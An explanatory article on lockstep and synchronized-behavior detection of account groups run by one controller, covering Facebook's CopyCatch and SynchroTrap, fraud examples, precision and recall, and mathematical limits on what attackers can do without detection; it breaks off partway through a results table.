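# Lockstep and synchronized-behavior detection: finding many accounts run by one controller

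## What is lockstep behavior, and why can it reveal a common controller?

Lockstep detection methods find groups of accounts that share one controller, meaning the person, group or program that decides what the accounts do, regardless of whose names are on them. The methods search activity records for lockstep behavior, in which a group of accounts repeatedly acts on the same targets at about the same times. A target can be a Facebook Page that accounts like, a product they review or a payee they send money to. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) described the system that Facebook ran against fraudulent Likes. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) described SynchroTrap, which also covered logins, photo uploads and other actions. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion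 and Account Reuse* (2026) lists lockstep methods among the classical ways of finding fraudulent accounts, and *FRAUDGUESS* (2025) presents a dashboard that analysts use to look for lockstep behavior in a financial institution's card payments.

Similar ideas appeared earlier in network security and in research on auction fraud. *BotMiner* (Gu, Perdisci and colleagues) looked for botnets, which are networks of infected computers under one operator, by grouping machines that were similar in both their communications and their malicious activity. *NetProbe* (Pandit, Chau and colleagues, 2007) represented eBay users and their transactions as a graph and searched it for the structure that fraudsters leave behind.

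The difficulty behind all of this work is that an account in a controlled group can look ordinary on its own. The auction fraudsters used some accounts to eventually cheat buyers and others, the accomplices, to give those accounts good ratings. The accomplices also traded with honest users, and Pandit and colleagues found that they behaved like "perfectly legitimate users". Only their dealings with the same set of fraud accounts revealed them. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse*, by He and Loh (2026), who work on fraud at the Southeast Asian ride-hailing and payments company Grab, gives a simpler example. One customer with a jailbroken phone, meaning one without its maker's restrictions, is weak evidence of fraud. If a merchant receives 1,000 payments and 99% of them come from jailbroken phones, fraud is close to certain. Yet banks' systems typically score each login session independently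 and so overlook the connections that mark a coordinated attack, according to *Spatio-Temporal Directed Graph Learning for Account Takeover Fraud Detection* (Nayebi Kerdabadi, Byron and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the American bank Capital One.

### Accounts, targets and times

To bring the group into view, investigators arrange the records as a bipartite graph: a network with two kinds of node, here accounts and payees, and links only between the two kinds. Each payment is a link, and each link carries the time of the payment. A table can hold the same information. In this invented example, six accounts pay four payees over one week:

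| Account | Payee W | Payee X | Payee Y | Payee Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mon 09:10 | – | Wed 14:02 | Fri 20:31 |
| 2 | Tue 18:40 | Mon 12:15 | – | – |
| 3 | Mon 09:25 | – | Wed 14:20 | Fri 20:05 |
| 4 | – | Thu 08:30 | Wed 14:10 | – |
| 5 | Mon 09:02 | Sat 11:00 | Wed 14:31 | Fri 20:44 |
| 6 | Thu 16:20 | – | – | Sun 10:15 |

No single row stands out, but accounts 1, 3 and 5 all paid W, Y and Z, and their payments to each payee fell within 40 minutes of one another. The time window, the span within which two actions count as simultaneous, applies to each payee separately, so these payments still match even though the group paid W on Monday and Z on Friday. Account 4 paid Y in the same half hour as the group, but its payments never coincided with the group's again. Account 5 also paid X on its own, as a real customer might, but it still matches accounts 1 and 3 on the other three payees.

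Most of the evidence here comes from repetition, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose two unrelated accounts each pay W once during the week, at a random moment. The chance that the two payments fall within an hour of each other is about 2 in 168, or 1.2%. The chance that this happens at W, Y and Z is 0.012 cubed, or less than two in a million. But a million customers who all paid these three payees form about 500 billion pairs, and more than 800,000 of those pairs would match at all three by chance. A usable method must therefore require more accounts or more shared targets than the toy table contains.

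### Three ways to control many accounts

A controller can create fake accounts, take over real ones, or recruit or rent accounts from the people who hold them.

Sybil accounts pose as separate people but have one controller. Rewards for signing up attract them. Finextra's *PayPal reveals 4.5 million accounts were ‘illegitimate’, shares plummet* reports that PayPal began offering $10 to people opening new accounts in 2021, and later found that bot farms had created many accounts. Banks' identity checks make fake accounts harder to create, but the European Banking Federation's *Paper trail ends in jail time for 1013 money mules* describes criminals using AI to invent identities that pass those checks.

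Account takeover gives the controller an account with a real holder and a real history. The FBI (2025) received more than 5,100 complaints about it between January and November 2025, with losses above $262 million. In Japan, criminals made 5,958 illegal transactions worth ¥524 billion through hijacked brokerage accounts in the first five months of 2025, according to regulators' figures in The Japan Times. Claims Journal (2025) explained that they typically used the accounts to buy thinly traded stocks, so that whoever had bought those stocks earlier could sell at the inflated price. The profit never passes through the victims' accounts, but those accounts have the stock they bought in common.

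The recruited accounts are mule accounts, which receive and pass on criminal money. Eurojust (2025), the European Union's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, reported on one group that had recruited hundreds of mules to launder money obtained through fake business emails. *What You Should Know About Money Mules*, by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), distinguishes witting mules, who disregard the warning signs, from unwitting ones, who may believe they are doing a job or helping a romantic partner. The European Banking Federation also mentions refugees from Ukraine whom criminals coerced into opening accounts.

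On Facebook, fake accounts were the smaller part of the problem. When Beutel and colleagues investigated 22 randomly chosen groups that CopyCatch had caught, 5 consisted of fake accounts. The other 17 consisted of real accounts, mostly because their holders had installed malicious browser extensions. Among accounts that promoted rogue Facebook apps, Cao and colleagues found that 28.6% were fake, malware had captured 42.9%, and social engineering (deceiving the holder) had captured 21.4%. Most of these accounts would have passed a check that the holder is a real person. Lockstep detection can catch them because it uses what the accounts did, regardless of who opened them. It also has to cope with accounts that both the holder and the controller use. The holder of an infected browser keeps using the account for ordinary purposes, and a money mule pays rent and buys groceries between the controller's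 transfers.

### Why controlled accounts act together

Cao and colleagues give two economic reasons why an attacker's accounts act in lockstep. The first, which they call resource constraints, is that machines and labor cost money. Attackers can buy, rent or infect computers, but rented ones run up charges and infected ones may go offline or recover at any time. Someone also has to fabricate or steal the accounts and manage them. An attacker therefore tends to run many accounts from a few machines in a limited time. The second reason is mission constraints. Customers in underground markets order a certain number of Likes or followers by a certain date, so many accounts act on the same target before the same deadline.

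The paper presents this explanation as speculation, and its evidence shows the synchrony but not the causes. In a plot of one week of photo uploads, those from 450 accounts that advertised diet pills form dense bands and come from a small set of internet addresses, while those from 450 randomly chosen normal accounts are scattered across the week and many addresses. On Instagram, 1,000 accounts from a campaign of about 7,000 followed the same users in batches, with pauses between, while 1,000 normal accounts showed little visible correlation. Facebook had already caught the diet-pill accounts, so the comparison doesn't show how many controlled groups behave less conspicuously.

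He and Loh have since made a fuller economic argument. Fraud of this kind is profitable only at scale, which requires scripts, and scripts leave the same traces on every account they run. Attackers must also get the money out before the platform freezes it, so their activity comes in bursts. The accounts that receive the money are scarce because each needs its own identity check or recruited mule, and the thousandth costs as much as the first. Attackers therefore reuse a few of them. He and Loh expect this pattern to weaken where attackers can cash out without identity checks, for instance through cryptocurrency services with lax controls.

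In both explanations, synchrony is a by-product of saving money and time, so a controller with plenty of machines and no deadline has much less reason to produce it. Gu and colleagues had already drawn this boundary for botnets. They expected bots under one operator to act alike because the operator programs them all with the same routine, and they excluded from their definition bots that the operator gives different orders one by one.

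### Precision, recall and missing labels

Precision, recall and false positive rate measure how well a detection method performs. Suppose a bank has 10,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to a controlled group. A method flags 120 accounts, and 80 of those are in the group. Its precision, the share of flagged accounts that are in the group, is 80 out of 120, or 67%. Its recall, the share of the group's accounts that it flags, is 80 out of 100, or 80%. Its false positive rate, the share of innocent accounts that it flags, is 40 out of 9,900, or 0.4%.

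A method with a low false positive rate can still have poor precision. If the same 100 accounts were at a bank with a million customers, and the recall and false positive rate were unchanged, the method would flag the same 80 controlled accounts along with about 4,000 innocent ones, and precision would drop to about 2%.

He and Loh combined evidence across accounts to detect promotion fraud at Grab. Fraudsters had registered thousands of accounts, used promotion codes to take free or nearly free trips, and split the proceeds with colluding drivers. If Grab had blocked every passenger who used a promotion, about 16% of those blocked would have been fraudsters. He and Loh instead looked for drivers with an abnormal concentration of promotional trips and flagged the passengers connected to them. On one day, this flagged 3,650 passengers, including 3,322 of the 3,337 known fraudsters, for a precision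 of 91% and a recall of more than 99%. With a stricter threshold, precision rose to 94% and recall fell to about 90%. The method uses shared targets but not exact timing, so it is related to lockstep detection but isn't an instance of it. The day was also at the peak of the attack, when fraudsters were plentiful, which makes high precision easier to reach.

Recall is hard to measure because it requires knowing every controlled account, including those that nobody has caught. Beutel and colleagues point out that no ground truth exists for whether a given Like is legitimate. According to He and Loh, reliable fraud labels arrive weeks to months late and cover only the cases that investigators had time to confirm. Incomplete labels can also greatly distort precision. In He and Loh's second case, which involved stolen credit cards, the method's precision was 17% when measured against the list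 of fraudsters in the police report. After reviewers examined flagged users who were missing from the list, the estimate rose to at least 87%.

Lockstep detection is attractive because it needs no labeled examples. A supervised classifier learns from accounts already marked as fraudulent or honest, so it tends to miss tactics that are absent from those examples. The designers of a lockstep method define a suspicious pattern in advance and search for it, so they can begin before anyone has confirmed a case. With *FRAUDGUESS*, for example, analysts could pick out a card that had made mostly $0.99 payments and favored one merchant, although the institution knew of no fraud on it. A person still has to find out what explains the pattern.

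### Common cause and common controller

Synchrony is evidence that accounts are not acting independently and that their behavior has a common cause, which may or may not be a common controller. The toy table could also describe three fans of the same bands, if W, Y and Z sold concert tickets and opened their sales at nine on Monday, two on Wednesday and eight on Friday. The calculation that gave odds of less than two in a million assumed payments at random moments, so it rules out only coincidence between unconnected accounts, not fans responding to the same ticket sales.

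The inference can be put as a comparison of odds:

odds of a controller after seeing synchrony = odds before × (chance of synchrony with a controller ÷ chance of synchrony without one)

The probability of seeing the pattern without a common controller has to include every innocent cause. Suppose one group in 1,000 has a common controller, and the pattern appears in 90% of controlled groups and 1% of other groups. Seeing the pattern then raises the probability of a common controller from 0.1% to only about 8%, even though the pattern is 90 times as likely in a controlled group.

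In their survey of social media research, *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior*, Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues (2024) distinguish degrees of organization behind synchronized behavior. In centralized coordination, a single actor, such as a botnet operator, dictates what the others do and when. In decentralized coordination, people organize among themselves. Behavior can also converge without any organization, as when users copy a viral trend. They add that the field still lacks well-defined null models, which describe how much synchrony to expect when nothing is being coordinated. How often innocent accounts act together therefore has to be measured, and the rate will differ between Likes, logins and payments.

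The survey's example of decentralized coordination is the small investors who organized on Reddit in January 2021 and drove up the price of GameStop shares. The hijackers in Japan also pushed up stock prices, by making many real brokerage accounts buy the same stocks. The two cases could look much alike in a table of accounts, stocks and times, even though the Reddit investors each decided to buy and the owners of the hijacked accounts did not. To tell them apart, an investigator needs evidence beyond the trades, such as which machines the logins came from and who had bought the stock beforehand.

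## How did CopyCatch find groups of accounts liking the same Pages?

Facebook lets each user like a Page only once, so anyone who wants to add 1,000 Likes to a Page needs 1,000 accounts. Facebook's defenses against phishing, malware and fake profiles make those accounts hard to acquire. Beutel and colleagues therefore expected sellers of Likes to reuse the same accounts for many customers' Pages, and they designed CopyCatch to search for groups of accounts that liked the same Pages. Its only input is a list of which account liked which Page and when. It doesn't use the Pages' subjects, the users' friendships or the machines they use.

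### The pattern CopyCatch searches for

The search looks for temporally coherent bipartite cores: groups of accounts that all liked the same Pages, each Page at about the same time. Three thresholds define an [n, m, Δt] core. The group must contain at least n accounts, they must share at least m Pages, and Δt is the tolerance in time. Write U′ for the accounts in the group, P′ for the Pages they share, and Lᵢⱼ for the time at which account i liked Page j. The definition then has four conditions:

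- |U′| ≥ n: the group has at least n accounts.
- |P′| ≥ m: the set has at least m Pages.
- A Like exists for every i in U′ and every j in P′: every account in the group liked every Page in the set.
- For each j in P′ there is a time tⱼ such that |tⱼ − Lᵢⱼ| ≤ Δt for every i in U′: on each Page, all the group's Likes fall within Δt of some central moment.

Since a Like can come up to Δt before or after the central moment, the time window for each Page is 2Δt long. In the previous section's toy payment table, accounts 1, 3 and 5 and payees W, Y and Z form a core with n = 3, m = 3 and Δt = 20 minutes.

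Much of the method's strength comes from giving each Page its own central moment tⱼ. The search can then follow a group across months and still require its members to like each Page within hours of one another. Facebook's patent *Detection of lockstep behavior* gives the example of three users who all like Page A at around 6:30 pm on December 15 and Page B at around 1:30 pm on February 15. A single window containing both events would have to span about two months, and it would also include every ordinary fan who happened to like both Pages in that time.

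Under the strict definition, a single missing or late Like removes an account from the core. Beutel and colleagues therefore relaxed it with a fourth parameter, ρ (rho), a fraction between 0 and 1. In a near core, each account i has to meet the conditions on Likes and times only for some subset P′ᵢ of the Pages, where |P′ᵢ| ≥ ρ|P′|, and different accounts can miss different Pages. With 25 Pages and ρ = 0.9, for example, an account must match on at least 23. Every strict core is also a near core, so the relaxation can only add to the accounts that the search flags, and the added accounts can include innocent ones.

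### Growing a group from one Like

Finding large cores in a bipartite graph is NP-hard even if we ignore when the Likes happened, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Trying all combinations is impractical because there are about 8 × 10³² ways to choose just five Pages out of 10 million.

CopyCatch starts from a guess and improves it. The guess consists of a set of m Pages and a center for each, which is the current estimate of tⱼ. Once these are fixed, it is easy to list the accounts that match on at least ρm of the Pages. The guess's score is the total number of matching Likes from those accounts. Accounts that fall short don't affect the score, since most users are innocent and need not fit into any group.

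Facebook's implementation uses the Page and time of a random Like from the whole graph as its first guess. In the first rounds, it collects accounts that liked that Page at about that time and looks for other Pages they have in common. Beutel and colleagues considered starting from users that other security systems had already flagged as suspicious, but rejected this because it would build in assumptions about attackers and might help some of them hide.

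The toy table shows how a group grows. Let m = 3 and Δt = 20 minutes, and let the seed be account 3's payment to W on Monday at 09:25. Account 1 paid W at 09:10, within the tolerance, but account 5 paid at 09:02, 23 minutes before the seed. Accounts 1 and 3 also both paid Y and Z, so the guess becomes W, Y and Z, with centers at the averages of their payment times, about 09:18, 14:11 and 20:18. Account 5 is now within 20 minutes of the center at W and Y, but not at Z, where it paid at 20:44, 26 minutes from the center.

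The algorithm then alternates between two steps. The first adjusts the center times while keeping the set of Pages fixed. For one Page at a time, it temporarily widens the tolerance, sorts the Likes of all accounts that now qualify, and slides a window of the normal width to the position that captures as many of them as possible. If the wider tolerance for Page Z is 30 minutes, account 5 qualifies. A 40-minute window from 20:05 to 20:45 captures all three Likes, so the center moves to 20:25 and account 5 joins the group.

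The second step adjusts the set of Pages and keeps the centers fixed. For each Page in the set, the algorithm looks for a replacement that matches every account the old Page matched, plus at least one more. This rule can reject a swap that would have helped later, but it never loses an existing match.

Beutel and colleagues proved that the process must eventually stop, because neither step can lower the score and the number of Likes limits how high it can go. At that point neither step can improve the group further, but it may not be the best group in the data. This is less of a drawback for fraud detection because the aim is to find every attack, and different seeds lead to different groups. Several attacks may be under way at once, each with its own accounts and Pages.

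### What the large-scale version gives up

This algorithm is too slow for Facebook if it runs one seed at a time, so Beutel and colleagues wrote a second version for MapReduce, which divides a computation among many machines. In each round, some processes compare every account with every candidate group. Then one process per group collects the matching accounts and computes new centers and a new set of Pages. This allows thousands of seeds to grow in parallel.

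CopyCatch simplifies both steps to run faster. The new center for a Page is the average time of the Likes already inside the window. The new set is the m Pages that cover the most accounts, and ties go to the Pages whose Likes are closest together in time. Neither rule guarantees that the score won't fall, so the proof of convergence no longer applies, and Facebook ran the program for a fixed number of rounds.

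In the toy table, averaging uses only the two payments to Z already inside the window, so the center stays at 20:18 and account 5 stays outside. If ρ = 1, the search ends with accounts 1 and 3 and misses account 5, a full member of the group. If ρ = 2/3, account 5 is included because it matches the group on W and Y. The relaxed definition therefore also makes up for some of the faster search's imprecision.

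A popular Page can collect a huge number of Likes around the time of the seed, so in the first two rounds the program uses only a random sample of the accounts it finds. To limit the data that machines send one another, each group keeps centers only for its current Pages, Pages that were nearly included, and a random sample of the rest.

On a cluster of more than 1,000 machines, Beutel and colleagues timed the program's first three rounds on data ranging from 760 million to 10.4 billion Likes. The running time only about doubled as the data grew more than tenfold. It also slightly more than doubled when they raised the number of seeds from 100 to 5,000. In a test with 1,000 seeds, the combined score of all the groups leveled off within a few rounds, so the lack of a proof that the program converges seems to matter little in practice. These tests did not measure whether the program found the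 right accounts.

### How well did it find them?

To test whether CopyCatch was running out of groups to find, Beutel and colleagues ran it 20 times on 3.3 billion Likes, with 1,000 new random seeds each time, and counted how many of the users it caught had not turned up in earlier runs. After the eleventh run, an average of 13% of the users caught were new. They took this as a sign that the program had found most of the attacks in the data.

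That conclusion holds better for large groups than for small ones. The 20 runs used 20,000 seeds, or about one for every 165,000 Likes. A group that produced hundreds of thousands of Likes would probably contain several of those seeds, while a group that produced 1,000 would most likely contain none. Repeated runs could therefore keep finding the same large groups and missing the small ones. No number of runs would find controlled accounts that don't form a core.

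In a second test, Beutel and colleagues generated an artificial graph with 38 million nodes on one side, 10 million on the other and 410 million links, and planted 20 attacks at random places in it. They set n = 50, m = 25 and ρ = 0.9, and gave each attacking account Likes within the time window on 95% of its target Pages. The smallest attacks had 50 accounts and 25 Pages, exactly the threshold size, and the largest had 1,000 accounts and 500 Pages. After one run from 5,000 random seeds, the program had caught few of the attackers in the threshold-size attacks, nearly all of those in the larger attacks, and no innocent users.

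The random seeds probably explain much of the difference. An attack at the threshold size has about 1,250 of the 410 million Likes, so the chance that at least one of the 5,000 seeds comes from it is about 1.5%. The largest attacks had 500,000 Likes each and would contain about six seeds on average. Beutel and colleagues suggest that a few more runs would catch most of what one run misses. That is plausible by this estimate for attacks several times the threshold size, but catching those at the threshold would take dozens of runs, unless honest Likes on the same Pages at the same times also served as seeds.

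The absence of false positives is also limited evidence that CopyCatch would avoid them on real data, because the innocent behavior in the artificial graph was random. The graph included nothing like a concert, news event or viral post, which could send thousands of real people to the same Pages in the same hour.

For real data, the best evidence comes from the 22 randomly chosen clusters mentioned in the previous section, which CopyCatch caught in February 2013. After intensive manual investigation, Beutel and colleagues concluded that deceit lay behind every one of them:

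| How the controller got the accounts | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Malicious browser extensions | 13 |
| Fake accounts | 5 |
| Stolen login details | 2 |
| Malware in the operating system | 1 |
| Social engineering | 1 |

Finding no innocent clusters in a sample of 22 is good evidence of high precision at the thresholds Facebook used, but it leaves some room for error. If 13% of all the clusters had been innocent, a random sample of 22 would still have contained no innocent ones about one time in 20. The investigators also judged clusters as wholes, so some could have contained a few bystanders. Outsiders can't repeat the test because Facebook kept the thresholds secret for security reasons. Beutel and colleagues attribute the rarity of false positives to the sparsity of the data, since any one user likes very few of the many millions of Pages and unrelated users seldom like many of the same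 ones.

A malicious extension runs in the account holder's own browser, so its Likes presumably came from the holder's usual computer and internet address, and only their timing revealed the group. Facebook's response suited accounts with real holders. It left them open, removed part of their Likes from the past month and blocked them from liking Pages for the next month.

Nobody measured recall on the real data. Beutel and colleagues report that the number of users caught in regular runs declined over about three months, which they interpret as a decline in fraudulent Likes. The number would also have declined if sellers of Likes had changed their methods and CopyCatch had stopped detecting the accounts they used.

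To obtain accounts whose status they knew, outside researchers later set up Facebook Pages as bait and bought Likes for them from "like farms", businesses that sell Likes in bulk. *Measuring, Characterizing, and Detecting Facebook Like Farms* (2017) reports that they collected 4,179 accounts from farms and 1,437 through Facebook's own advertising. An earlier paper from the project, *Combating Fraud in Online Social Networks* (2015), tested a graph co-clustering algorithm, which groups users and Pages together, on such accounts. The algorithm separated one farm's accounts neatly from ordinary users but produced false positives for the others. The researchers attributed this to stealthier farms whose accounts also liked popular Pages and so resembled normal users. They placed CopyCatch in the same family of methods but didn't run it, so the result gives reason for caution about CopyCatch's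 recall without measuring it.

### What a greedy attacker can still gain

Tests on past attacks can't show how much protection a defender is guaranteed when attackers know the rules, so Beutel and colleagues analyzed the problem mathematically. They assumed that an attacker controls N′ accounts and has M′ Pages to promote, and that the defender catches every [n, m, Δt] core. They then considered how many Likes the attacker could add without forming one.

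They first considered a greedy attacker, who takes the Pages one at a time and gives each as many Likes as possible, all at once. On the first m − 1 Pages, the attacker can use all N′ accounts, because a core needs at least m Pages. From the next Page on, the accounts already have m − 1 Pages in common, and any n of them that liked one more together would complete a core. Each of the remaining M′ − (m − 1) Pages can therefore receive only n − 1 Likes. The total is

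(m − 1)N′ + (n − 1)(M′ − (m − 1)) = (m − 1)N′ + (n − 1)M′ − (n − 1)(m − 1).

If n = 20 and m = 5 (illustrative values, not Facebook's own), and an attacker has 1,000 accounts and 100 Pages, the first four Pages receive 1,000 Likes each (4,000 in total) and the other 96 receive 19 each (1,824 in total). The attacker gets 5,824 of the 100,000 Likes that the accounts could give to those Pages. The uneven distribution hurts a business that sells Likes even more than the low total does, because 4 customers get everything they ordered and 96 get almost nothing.

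Waiting between orders helps an attacker only a little. If the accounts like four Pages together in January and the next order comes in July, the January Likes still count, because each Page has its own window. The accounts are still one Page short of a core. With a one-week window, the attacker can add at most 19 Likes to a new Page in any week without completing a core, or fewer than three a day. At that pace, it would take about a year to bring the Page to 1,000 Likes. If a single window covered the whole group, the January Likes would stop counting once that window had passed.

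Beutel and colleagues call this effect multi-user rate limiting. Ordinary rate limits apply to each account separately, so a large group can easily get around them. If each account may like one new Page a day, 1,000 accounts can still give a Page 1,000 Likes in a day. CopyCatch limits what accounts can do together, and it can do so strictly without hindering an individual who likes many Pages in one evening.

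In the example, raising m from 5 to 10 would increase the attacker's total from 5,824 to 10,729, mainly because all 1,000 accounts could then like nine Pages without being flagged. Raising n from 20 to 50 instead would increase it to 8,704. Lower thresholds restrict the attacker more but flag more innocent groups, so how strong a guarantee the defender can get depends on how often unrelated users happen to like the same Pages at around the same times.

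The guarantee assumes that the defender catches every core and keeps old Likes in the search. The actual program starts from random seeds and often misses small groups in a single run. It is most likely to miss attacks that stay close to the thresholds. Facebook's test data covered periods from weeks to several months, and Likes from January limit an attacker in July only if the search still includes January.

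### Why nobody knows the best possible attack

A stronger guarantee would give the largest number of Likes that any attacker, greedy or not, could place on M′ Pages from N′ accounts without forming a core. Ignoring when the Likes occur, finding this number is the Zarankiewicz problem, which the Polish mathematician Kazimierz Zarankiewicz posed in 1951. In a table with a row for each account and a column for each Page, it is the largest number of cells one can fill without filling every cell where some n rows and m columns cross. No general formula is known.

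Mathematicians do have upper bounds. Beutel and colleagues use one that Zoltán Füredi published in 1996:

(n − m + 1)^(1/m) · N′ · M′^(1 − 1/m) + M′m + m · N′^(2 − 2/m).

For the example with 1,000 accounts and 100 Pages, the last term alone is about 315,000, but only 100,000 Likes are possible, so the bound is correct but useless here. Beutel and colleagues acknowledge that this happens for larger n and m at realistic numbers of accounts and Pages.

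An older bound is tighter in this example. Kővári, Sós and Turán proved it in 1954 with a counting argument, and *The history of degenerate (bipartite) extremal graph problems* (Füredi and Simonovits, 2013) gives the proof. There are about 75 million ways to choose 5 Pages out of 100. If no core exists, at most 19 accounts can have liked all five Pages in any such combination. The number of combinations liked by each account, added up over all 1,000 accounts, is therefore at most 19 × 75 million, an average of about 1.4 million per account. An account that has liked 46 Pages has liked nearly that many combinations. Spreading the Likes evenly uses up the fewest combinations, so the attacker can't do better than about 46 Pages per account, or 46,000 Likes in all. The general formula from 1954 is slightly looser and gives about 49,000.

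At these thresholds, no arrangement can deliver half of the 100,000 Likes at once without forming a core. This bound is much weaker than the greedy limit of 5,824, and the true maximum lies between the two. Larger thresholds weaken the guarantee further. With n = 50 and m = 25, the values from the artificial test, the 1954 formula also gives a limit above 100,000, so it no longer constrains the attacker.

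Beutel and colleagues take some comfort in the difficulty of the problem. Most proofs in this area establish a limit without showing how to reach it, so an attacker who wanted the best arrangement would have to solve a problem that mathematicians have failed to solve for decades. But an attacker only needs an arrangement that is good enough to sell, so the defender can rely on the proven limits but not on the attacker's ignorance.

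Recent progress has not closed the gap. In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Nobili and Langer (2026) had language models write and refine programs that fill such tables, and determined three exact values for the first time. The largest was for a table of 12 by 22 cells, much smaller than the 1,000 by 100 table in the example above. It can have at most 132 filled cells without containing three rows and three columns that cross only in filled cells. In *Sharper Zarankiewicz and Diagonal Bipartite Ramsey Bounds*, Mubayi (2026) improved the general bound for square tables that are at least half full, with a proof that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found. The improvement applies to blocks whose size grows with the table. CopyCatch's situation is closer to that of fixed-size blocks in an ever larger table, for which the theorem doesn't improve the known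 rate of growth.

CopyCatch also differs from the classical problem in two ways. It flags near cores as well as complete ones, so an attacker must stop before reaching the classical maximum number of Likes. But it flags only Likes that fall close together in time, so an attacker who goes slowly enough can eventually exceed that maximum. An infinitely wide time window would make the limit on Likes permanent, but coincidental matches among honest users would never expire either. As Facebook narrows the window, it flags fewer honest users but lets a patient attacker add Likes faster.

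## How did SynchroTrap find accounts that were only loosely synchronized?

CopyCatch relies on Facebook's rule that a user can like a Page only once. Each account therefore has only one time per Page to check against the window. Most other actions have no such limit. An account can log in from the same internet connection every day or upload 50 photos in an evening. If it has logged in ten times from each of five connections, there are 100,000 ways to pick one login per connection to compare with other accounts. According to Cao and colleagues, the computation CopyCatch needs would grow exponentially with the number of repeated actions.

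SynchroTrap compares accounts two at a time. It measures how much of their activity coincides over a period such as a week, keeps the pairs that are similar enough, and joins those pairs into groups. Two accounts can count as similar even if some of their actions don't match, which is why Cao and colleagues describe the synchrony as loose.

### When two actions match

SynchroTrap represents each action as a triple ⟨U, T, C⟩, where U is the account, T is the time, and C is the constraint object, which two actions must share to match. The name refers to the limited resources and specific missions that make attackers' accounts act together. If attackers run many accounts from a few machines, C can be the IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. If they are filling a customer's order, C can be the target, such as a Page or an Instagram account to be followed. Whoever runs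 SynchroTrap can also require actions to share both the target and the IP address.

Actions by two different accounts i and j match if

Cᵢ = Cⱼ and |Tᵢ − Tⱼ| ≤ T_sim,

where T_sim is the time window, for example one hour. Logins from one address at 09:10 and 09:50 match. Logins at 09:10 and 10:30 do not, and neither do two simultaneous logins from different addresses. CopyCatch has to find a central moment for each Page, but SynchroTrap doesn't need one because it compares the two times directly.

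SynchroTrap analyzes each kind of action separately, so it never compares one account's logins with another's Likes. Cao and colleagues chose this design because attackers often use a group of accounts for only one purpose. A hijacked account might upload spam photos while its owner keeps liking Pages and installing apps. If SynchroTrap compared all kinds of actions together, the owner's activity could hide the uploads.

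### How similar two accounts are

The measure of similarity is the Jaccard similarity: the actions two accounts have in common, divided by all the distinct actions of both. A matched pair of actions counts as one. For a single constraint object, this gives

similarity = matched actions ÷ (actions of i + actions of j − matched actions).

Suppose two accounts each log in ten times from the same address during a week, and six of the logins match. Their similarity at that address is 6 ÷ (10 + 10 − 6) = 6/14, or about 0.43. The subtraction avoids counting the six matches twice.

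The overall similarity is the total number of matches across all constraint objects divided by the total number of distinct actions. If each of the two accounts also logged in five times from its holder's home, their similarity at the shared address would still be 0.43, but their overall similarity would fall to 6/24, or 0.25. SynchroTrap can keep a pair if its similarity is high on at least one object or if its overall similarity is high. The first criterion suits logins and photo uploads, where the object is an IP address. Facebook used the overall similarity for Likes, Instagram follows and app installations. A user can do each of these only once per target, so the similarity on a single target is always 0 or 1.

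In the toy payment table, with a 40-minute window, accounts 1 and 3 have an overall similarity of 1. Accounts 1 and 5 score 3/4 because account 5 also paid X on its own. Accounts 1 and 4 match only at Y and score 1/4. A threshold of 0.5 would keep accounts 1, 3 and 5 and drop account 4.

As Account 5's lower score shows, unmatched actions reduce the overall Jaccard similarity because they enlarge its denominator. CopyCatch doesn't have this weakness, since it ignores whatever an account does outside the group's Pages. Two accounts that like the same ten Pages together, and nothing else, have a similarity of 1. If each also likes 30 Pages that week that the other doesn't, their similarity drops to 10/70, or 0.14. A controller can exploit this by adding harmless Likes at random, and the real owner of a hijacked account lowers the similarity unintentionally through their own activity.

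### Joining pairs into groups

SynchroTrap drops all pairs of accounts whose similarity is below the threshold. The remaining pairs form a graph in which each link connects two similar accounts. SynchroTrap then finds the graph's connected components. Two accounts are in the same component if a path of links connects them.

Single-linkage clustering, a standard method, would give the same result. It starts with every account in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters that contain the most similar pair of accounts, one from each. If it stops when no such pair reaches 0.4, no links of at least 0.4 remain between clusters. Every merge used such a link, so a path of links connects all the accounts inside each cluster. The clusters are therefore the connected components, as Stanford NLP's *Single-link and complete-link clustering* explains. Merging is slow because each step depends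 on the last, so Cao and colleagues chose to search for components, which many machines can do in parallel.

Accounts in a cluster are connected by a path of links, and only neighbors on the path have to be similar. Suppose accounts A, B and C have ten actions each and the threshold is 0.3. B matches A on five of its actions and C on the other five. Each pair shares 5 of 15 distinct actions, a similarity of 0.33, so both pairs are linked. A and C have a similarity of 0, but they end up in the same cluster because both are linked to B. More accounts can join at either end in the same way. Stanford NLP calls this chaining and contrasts it with complete-linkage clustering, which requires every pair in a cluster to be similar. That method would keep A and C apart, but a single unusual member can cause it to split a real group.

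Chaining can help an investigator when a controller works through its accounts in overlapping shifts, because it connects the first and last accounts even if they never act together. It can also connect innocent people who use the same busy network at different hours. On one day of Facebook logins, most IP addresses had fewer than 100 users, but a few had more than 100,000.

Facebook reduced the harm to such people by removing only actions that matched at least one action of every other account in the cluster. No action in the example matches both of the other accounts, so A, B and C would lose nothing, though they could still have to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated programs. A controlled group that works in shifts would also keep its actions under this rule.

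### Daily and weekly jobs

More than 600 million people used Facebook each day at the time, too many to compare every pair. SynchroTrap compares only accounts that acted on the same constraint object. Each day, it counts the matches for every such pair and the total actions of each account. A weekly job adds up the daily counts, calculates the similarities and forms the clusters. The daily counts miss matches between actions on opposite sides of midnight, but these are rare because the matching window is at most a few hours.

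Popular objects still require many comparisons, since 100,000 users of one IP address form about 5 billion pairs. SynchroTrap therefore cuts the day into overlapping stretches, each twice as long as the time window, and compares only accounts that acted in the same stretch. On 200 machines, the daily jobs took a few hours and the weekly ones up to about 15 hours. The system can't stop an attack as it happens, but Facebook can build faster filters from the IP addresses, apps and Pages that a detected group used.

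### What it caught in August 2013

Cao and colleagues report one month of results from five uses of SynchroTrap on Facebook and Instagram. They count each large cluster as a campaign.

| Action | Constraint object | Campaigns | Accounts | Precision in samples | Accounts other methods had not caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page Like | Page | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% | 555,000 |
| Instagram follow | Followed account | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% | 523,000 |
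| App installation | App | 74 | 164,000 | 100% | 164,000 |
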